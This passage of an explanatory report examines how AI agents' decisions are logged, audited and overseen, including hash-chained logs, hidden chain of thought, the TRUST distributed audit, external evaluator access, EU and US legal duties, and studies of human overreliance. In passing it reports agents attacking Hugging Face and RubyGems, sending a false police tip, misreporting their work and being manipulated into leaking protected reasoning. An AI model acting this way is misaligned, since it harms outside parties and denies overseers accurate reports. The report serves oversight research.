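Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If somebody changes the certificate's date in entry 40, h_40 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that people can still alter it but a reader can tell. The airline could hide a change to entry 40 by recalculating every hash from h_40 onward. To limit this, it could send the latest hash to an outside party every hour, so that it could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

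A decision is harder to reproduce when a language model made it. Software that compares two dates should return the same answer every time, but the agent may not, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by September. The airline should therefore store the model version, the prompt and every tool result. If the same model is still available, the airline can rerun the request 20 times. Nineteen refusals would mean the original refusal was typical, while only three would mean it was unusual and the airline has a reliability problem.

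### Evidence that supports a decision and events that influenced it

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues represent an agent's run as a graph. Its points are items, such as a certificate or a tool result, and steps, such as a booking lookup, and labelled links show how they relate. One kind of link records that the certificate supports the claim of illness, and another that something caused a step, whether or not it justified that step. They call the full graph execution provenance. Evidence tracing is a narrower view that keeps the links about support, contradiction and the origin of content, and drops the causal and procedural ones.

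Suppose two agents pay the pneumonia refund, but only one would have refused it if the passenger lacked gold status. The same booking and certificate support both payments, so an auditor who sees only the evidence view can confirm that the policy justified the refund but can't tell which agent relied on gold status. An auditor who sees only causes may be unable to tell whether a payment was justified. For example, a false note in the agent's memory might lead it to pay a refund, and a perfect record of that influence would give no reason to think the payment was right.

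The evidence the lawyer needs depends on his complaint. If he argues that rule 3 entitled his client to a refund, he needs evidence supporting that claim and can ignore how the agent reached its decision. If he argues that the airline treats passengers without gold status worse, he needs to show that status influenced the agent's decisions, and the airline's logs will probably not be enough. He would have to compare many decisions or get the agent rerun.

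Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on recording and checking agents' behaviour, and found three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as debugging, security and audit.
- No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- Few systems report traces that are tamper-evident or attested, meaning that a trusted component vouches for how the record came about.

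The third gap is the most troubling for the passenger's lawyer, because an airline could buy very detailed logging and still be unable to prove that nobody had edited the logs. But the evidence for this gap is somewhat weak. Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, without an independent second coder, and they caution that systems missing from their tables may still exist. Much of the unrefereed work in the collection concerns runtime enforcement and observability, where they see the sharpest gaps. Some systems may also protect their logs even though the papers about them don't mention it.

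### What model providers let customers see

An airline that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can store the raw chain of thought. If it rents a closed model, it typically gets a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes with an encrypted block. The airline's software can send the block back with the next request so the model can continue its earlier reasoning, but the airline can't read the block.

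OpenAI calls the hidden text protected reasoning. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives two reasons for protecting it: the text can reveal information that the model withheld from its answer, and it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Reproducing a model's abilities by training another model on its output is called distillation. In the campaign that OpenAI describes, which began by early July 2026, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking any encryption.

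Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, described a similar arrangement. Customers received a summary of the model's thinking and an encrypted copy of the full text, and they paid for the full thinking, not the summary. Anthropic said the purpose was to prevent misuse. Google's documentation for its Gemini models in the same year described "thought summaries" and encrypted "thought signatures" that carry the reasoning from one request to the next.

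On safety, OpenAI argues that a copied model may keep the original's hacking skill but lose its safeguards. To test how much the exact reasoning matters, it trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of offensive skills. That may be right, but the evidence is mixed, and hiding the reasoning also keeps it from every auditor who has no intention of copying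 the model.

The restriction has become hard to get around. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI itself, however, monitored the full record of each run, including the chain of thought, during Astra's internal development and use.

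O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to trace faults in long automated jobs. He concedes that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but argues that it often shows the first sign that a process is going wrong.

He also describes a technical change that makes one useful audit impossible. If someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's system now drops the protected reasoning that followed it. Suppose an expert working for the lawyer wants to delete the gold status from the booking result, keep the agent's original reasoning, and see whether the agent still makes the same decision. That would separate the direct effect of gold status from its effect through the written reasoning. But her edit makes the system drop the reasoning, so she can only rerun the whole request.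 She can still learn whether gold status changes the outcome, but not whether it does so directly or through the reasoning.

A summary is a weak substitute in an audit, because the auditor can't see what it leaves out.

Publishing all chains of thought could lead companies to train them to look safe. A sealed copy might work better. The airline would store the encrypted block and deposit its hash with an outside party, and the provider would decrypt the block only for a court or an agreed auditor. The hash would prove that nobody had swapped the block. The provider would have to agree in advance to decrypt it and keep the ability to do so for years.

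### Dividing the audit among many auditors

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a way to audit reasoning without showing all of it to any one auditor:

1. Providers submit reasoning traces, and the system mixes them together to hide who sent each one.
2. Software splits every trace into small pieces on five levels, from the overall goal down to a single operation.
3. Each piece goes to programs, language models or people, depending on its difficulty and the kind of check it needs.
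4. The auditors vote. Each one first submits a hash of the vote and reveals the vote later, so that nobody can copy anyone else's.
5. A piece passes if it gets enough votes, and a weighted total over all the pieces decides the result for the trace. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, stores the votes and outcomes, while the reasoning itself stays off the ledger.

For a refund, a program could compare the dates while a person judged whether a letter described an illness. Auditors stake money. In the paper's example, an honest human auditor earns an average of 3 units per piece and a malicious one loses 4.

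Huang and colleagues claim that the system gives correct results with up to 30% malicious participants. Their formula allows a quick check of what that requires. If a share ρ of the human auditors always vote wrongly on purpose, and the honest ones make mistakes at a rate ε, the chance that any one vote is correct is

(1 − ρ)(1 − ε)

With the paper's example values, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, each auditor has a 63% chance of voting correctly. A simple majority of five such auditors would be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 91%. But if 30% of the human auditors are malicious, the chance of a correct vote falls to 49%, and adding more auditors makes the majority less reliable. For larger panels to be more reliable, the honest auditors would have to be right more than 71% of the time, unless programs and models settled most of the pieces. The formula also assumes that auditors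 make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models that share blind spots.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues offer some support. They tested TRUST on several open models' reasoning about maths, medicine, science and the humanities, including 200 samples with a correct label for each step. They report that TRUST found flaws effectively and resisted coordinated attacks much better than a centralised auditor. The traces came from models answering questions, so the results don't show how well TRUST would audit an agent's tool calls.

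Splitting the trace also hides some of what an auditor of refunds would look for. An auditor may accept "The letter recommends rest, so the passenger was ill" without seeing that another piece mentions gold status. The auditors judge whether a step is sound, which doesn't show whether it drove the decision. The voting also doesn't show whether a provider has left out its most embarrassing traces.

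### Outsiders who were allowed in

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from reasoning that companies normally hide. The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought as well as their messages and actions.

A good log of commands and messages might have been enough to count the agents that took part. But the investigators also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and they probably couldn't have inferred that motive with any confidence from actions alone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the investigation, wrote that not having chain-of-thought transcripts would have greatly hampered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

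The conclusion about motive still depends on the traces, so the investigators would have missed any reasons that the agents didn't write down. The investigators also relied on OpenAI for the records and had little time with them, so they only partly met the condition of access. An outsider who gets all the evidence from the company under investigation can't confirm from that evidence alone that nothing is missing.

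UK AISI had a different problem. Exame reported that a temporary restriction let it process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's motive was probably understandable, since sending the text through a competitor's model could reveal what OpenAI was trying to protect. But the restriction left AISI relying on a model made by the company it was evaluating. An open-weight model on AISI's own computers might have satisfied both sides, although it would perhaps have been a weaker monitor.

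Giving outsiders access has helped before. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two security flaws in it. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI also gave UK AISI the chains of thought of the models that monitor safety in its products.

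These arrangements are voluntary and can end quickly. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models until US authorities had done so. The White House had reportedly asked for the delay, and neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. It adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. A passenger's lawyer is very unlikely to get access that even a government institute can't count on.

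### What the law requires

Three legal duties are easy to confuse, and only the first two appear clearly in the main rules.

| Duty | Where it appears | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Log events | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | An execution log |
| Give reasons | EU AI Act, Article 86; EU data protection law; US credit rules | A short, accurate explanation of the main factors |
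| Preserve the model's reasoning | No express duty in any of these rules | |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides a system and the company that uses it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the logs to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. It doesn't require them to record why the system found a match.

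These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The list covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but doesn't mention airline refunds, so these duties would apply to a bank's lending agent but probably not to the airline's agent.

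Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses the output of most listed high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Since this right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

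EU data protection law already goes further in some cases, entitling people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

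A company that handed over 3,000 tokens of chain of thought would therefore probably fail to meet the duty. The rerun test for gold status produces something close to the kind of explanation the court suggested, and the airline could run it without reading any reasoning. It's less clear that the passenger could demand such an explanation, because a refused €420 refund may not affect her significantly enough for the right to apply.

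US credit rules are unusually specific about accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and a lender that used a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

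That amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, so an agent's own record is a risky basis for the letter. Suppose a lending agent refuses an applicant because her bank statement shows payments to a debt adviser, but its record gives low income as the reason. Her income may well be low, so a clerk would find nothing wrong with that reason. But if the agent would have approved her without those payments, a letter citing low income would be inaccurate. The lender should rerun the case to test for such factors before relying on the record.

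**Preserving reasoning.** The articles of the AI Act above don't mention a model's chain of thought, and a duty to explain a decision doesn't require keeping everything the model wrote while reaching it. Regulation B comes closest to such a requirement. Lenders must generally keep the statement of reasons, and any recorded information they used in evaluating a consumer's application, for 25 months. A lawyer could argue that this information includes an agent's chain of thought, but the text doesn't settle the question, and a lender that rents its model may never have received the chain of thought. In the United States, companies that expect to be party to a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence. That duty could cover traces a company already holds, but it doesn't require the company to create them.

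### Does accountability need readable reasoning?

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't sacrifice the ability to scrutinise their systems for more capability. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only later. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

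The false tip shows why readable reasoning might matter. A log can show that the agent sent the tip, but not whether it believed the tip, treated the police form as part of an exercise, or meant to mislead someone. The developer would have to fix a different fault in each case. People deciding how much blame the developer deserves might also want to know which it was, and without readable reasoning they may have only the developer's guess.

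Many ordinary disputes, though, can be settled without knowing the agent's reasoning. In 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The passenger's screenshot of the conversation was enough evidence. If a company is responsible for its agent's decisions regardless of the agent's reasons, it can't escape responsibility by making those reasons unreadable. The reasoning matters more when a claim depends on motive or unequal treatment, or when investigators want to prevent another incident.

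Privacy is a strong objection to keeping every trace. In the pneumonia case, the agent may repeat the passenger's medical information several times in its chain of thought, and the longer the airline keeps that text, the greater the risk of a leak. The airline could reduce the risk by deleting the certificate and keeping only its hash. If the passenger contested the decision, she could supply her original file, and the airline could use the hash to confirm that it was the one she had sent. This wouldn't work if she had lost the file or had only a new photograph of the same page, so the airline would have to keep the certificate until the period for complaints had passed.

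Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing all access. In C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' rights and decides how much the person may see. It also held that a law may not always put the secret first. Courts could treat a chain of thought similarly, by letting an independent expert read it in confidence. A private reading of one trace gives a competitor almost nothing to train on.

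The cost of an audit depends mostly on who has to read the chains of thought. At 3,000 tokens each, the chains of thought for a million refunds would take up roughly 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If a person needs ten minutes to read one, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours. Reading a random 1% would still take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one auditor.

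## Do people who see the reasoning trust the right decisions?

An auditor may read an agent's record months after a decision, but rule 4 of the refund policy requires an employee to judge any refund above €500 before it goes out. The airline can choose how much of the agent's reasoning to show her. In experiments, people who saw an AI's reasoning usually accepted more of its answers. That helped when the answers were right, but there is much less evidence that seeing the reasoning helped people reject wrong answers.

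### Two kinds of acceptance

A person relies on an agent appropriately if she accepts its right decisions and rejects its wrong ones. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes reliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude. For example, a clerk could say in a survey that she distrusts the agent and still approve every refund it proposes.

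Researchers measure reliance by giving people a mix of right and wrong decisions and counting how many of each they accept. For example, suppose a clerk reviews 200 proposed refunds, half of which break the policy, under three conditions.

| | No reasoning | Persuasive reasoning | Informative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refunds approved, out of 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong refunds approved, out of 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
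| All approvals | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Correct judgements, out of 200 | 120 | 120 | 160 |

The persuasive reasoning raises approvals by 40%, and the clerk would probably say she trusts the agent more. But she is no better at telling right refunds from wrong ones. With the informative reasoning, total approvals stay the same, but she makes 40 more correct judgements.

Persuasive reasoning can look like an improvement if the agent is usually right. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong, and the clerk approves the same shares of right and wrong refunds as before. When she sees the reasoning, her correct judgements rise from 600 to 780 because she rejects fewer right refunds, but she also approves 30 wrong refunds instead of 20.

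Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the people and the best human-AI team. Then anything that makes people defer to the AI more often can raise accuracy. They therefore ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as its users. Help from the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

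Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models in 2025. Explanations in their experiment tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, according to *PaperTrail* (2026).

### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included the reasoning traces themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. The AI got four of the problems wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

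Each participant saw one of five displays, with 25 people assigned to each. The full traces came from DeepSeek R1, and other models wrote the summaries and explanations.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
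| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they're correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

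False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when participants saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the other displays. So the reasoning helped a little, but people who read the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which would be a poor result for a clerk who has to stop bad refunds.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the arguments for and against. But each display produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a 7-point drop.

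Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full traces and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. Participants' sense of understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation came from the model that gave the answer. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

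When participants found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace seems to have worked as a warning, because most of the answers that came with one were wrong. An airline that edits its agent's reasoning to read more smoothly could remove that warning.

Most users of commercial models see a summary instead of the full trace, and summaries kept only some of the full trace's benefit. But the benefit may depend on what the reader already knows. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, 79.2% with a summary and 63.6% with the full trace. These percentages probably rest on few judgements, since the researchers had chosen people who were unlikely to know the answers. Still, an experienced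 clerk who knows the refund policy may do better with a short record than with pages of reasoning.

### The errors readers notice

Readers of flawed reasoning are much better at noticing a false statement than a missing one. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 moral situations, each described by a picture and a short text. A model wrote reasoning that led to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also made the wording hedged, neutral or confident.

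Each of 800 online workers saw one case. They reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

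A reader can notice a missing step only by working out for herself what should be there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Missing steps were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models.

Confident wording made errors harder to notice. Readers reported an error in 40.5% of the confidently worded cases, compared with 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. The wording hardly changed their agreement or trust.

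In the flawed cases, people who reported an error trusted the system less than those who missed it, with average trust ratings of 1.99 and 3.12. People who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for mistakes, so this doesn't prove that noticing the error caused the distrust.

The airline's decision record might make missing steps easier to notice. A clerk could easily overlook that a paragraph of reasoning never gives the certificate's date, but she would probably notice an empty date field. A field containing a date also leaves no room for phrases like "it is evident that". Park and colleagues didn't test forms, though, and a form can reveal only the omissions its designer anticipated. If it has no field for the name of the person who signed the certificate, the clerk may not think to check.

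The study can't show whether people trust a verdict more when it comes with reasoning, because every participant saw some reasoning. It may also overstate how many errors people notice in ordinary use, since the first question asked them to look for one. But some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

### Too long until something goes wrong

Many people don't read the reasoning at all. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 employees of a technology company and 10 software engineering students about the reasoning messages that coding agents display. Participants said the messages gave them insight into the agent, but complained they were long, repetitive or full of unfamiliar terms. One compared them to the agent talking to itself. Engineers usually didn't think the messages were worth the effort.

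They changed their minds about the reasoning when the output was wrong. One engineer said that reasoning got in his way when the code was correct but became important when the code had errors. Another recalled scanning the reasoning to find out why the agent had returned nothing else. This finding rests on what two of the four interviewees remembered doing.

Reading the trace only after a visible failure is sensible for an engineer whose program has crashed, but the clerk with a misdated certificate would have to read it even when nothing seems wrong, because the payment looks the same as a proper one.

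The observational study *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hard that is. Four professional engineers used a coding agent to write a script that copies data between spreadsheets. Three of them read the agent's plan carefully. Their attention fell once the agent started working and the screen filled with text, and two of them looked away. They then checked the finished spreadsheet rather than the code that produced it. None could later say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

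The researchers worry about this loss of attention, but checking the spreadsheet was a reasonable use of limited time on a simple task. It would be less reasonable if the airline planned to run the same script on thousands of bookings, some with unusual fares missing from the test spreadsheet.

Records of ordinary chats give a broader but less detailed picture. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. Among replies to claims or recommendations that users could check, 28.7% questioned or disputed the answer. When users were looking for information, visible reasoning was associated more with disputing the answer than with asking for evidence. The data don't show whether the reasoning prompted the dispute or whether the user was right. They also don't include checks that users made elsewhere without mentioning them in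 the chat.

### Displays that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easier. A clerk might need ten minutes to read a 3,000-token chain of thought, but only 20 seconds to open a certificate with the date highlighted. The experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account. According to *PaperTrail*, giving people sources they could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones.

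In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to find a better display for a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants supervised the agent through its ordinary trace of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent when it reported putting three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

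The second study compared three summaries of completed runs. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

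Participants who saw the flowchart focused on the process and often accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. The third display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. One participant liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. But each display came with different questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People also took longer with the requirements display.

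In the third study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. They balanced the tasks between this new display and the ordinary trace. Correct judgements rose from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new display, which is only two more out of 48. The researchers' averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

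Participants who caught a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. These differences are uncertain because the study had so few people, but the rise in confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how sure its users feel.

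How the researchers marked the requirements may explain some of that confidence. If the agent falsely recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display still marked it as met with a green tick. The airline could avoid this by showing a tick only after software has checked the entry against the execution log. The illness field should have no tick because it requires judgement.

Users' speed and satisfaction are easier to improve than their judgement. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentGUI* that their visual display helped people find key elements of an agent's trace 38% faster, but finding an element isn't the same as judging whether it's correct. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan and colleagues describe an interactive graph of a model's reasoning that increased users' trust and sense of control. Those results alone don't show that users rejected more wrong answers.

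The airline might benefit more from a short argument against each refund, since the two-sided display reduced acceptance of wrong exam answers the most. TRACE, the proposed record format, already has a field for objections. An objection such as "the letter recommends rest but doesn't name an illness" gives the clerk something specific to check. She would probably learn to ignore the field if every refund carried a generic warning.

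### From exam questions to long agent runs

A refund decision is much like the questions in these experiments, because the policy usually gives one right answer and the decision record fits on a screen. The clerk also has an advantage over the exam participants because she can open the certificate. The lessons about sources and missing information should therefore apply fairly well to refunds.

The percentages probably won't hold in everyday work. In the exam experiment and the final browser study, half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew they were there to judge them. A clerk who sees one bad refund in 50 may stop looking carefully after a morning of good ones. The browser participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do every day.

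Long runs are harder to judge, and their results may not be simply right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a model's output can be partly correct or subjective, so counting how often people accept right and wrong answers doesn't always work. In the first browser study, one participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, got five of the six and decided that was good enough. In the aquarium task, three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation.

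Even the later browser studies asked people to judge an answer after the agent had finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure whether the new display would help someone stop a harmful action in time.

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, recommend that agents explain their plan before a long run begins, especially when poor execution would have serious consequences. They also suggest that agents state their assumptions and uncertainties, and warn that people may treat agreement between several agents as confirmation even when the agents share an assumption. Their paper contains no experiment, but the four engineers also paid most attention to the plan. A plan can't include problems the agent discovers later, so the person would still need to be told to look again when the agent departs from the plan.

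For refunds, the order in which the clerk sees information may matter as much as the information itself. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports a study of planted misinformation in which 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying its answer. Those who relied on it too much kept returning to what it had written. The difference may only reflect how careful people already were, but the airline could try to encourage the more careful habit. It could show the clerk the certificate first and ask her to enter its date, then reveal the agent's record and highlight any difference.

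The airline can test this by mixing refund proposals it knows are wrong into the clerks' normal work, with the payment tool disabled for those cases. Some clerks would see the agent's record first and others the certificate first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 46% to 30%, the airline would need about 140 wrong proposals in each group, and more if a few clerks judged most of them. It should also count the correct proposals that clerks reject.
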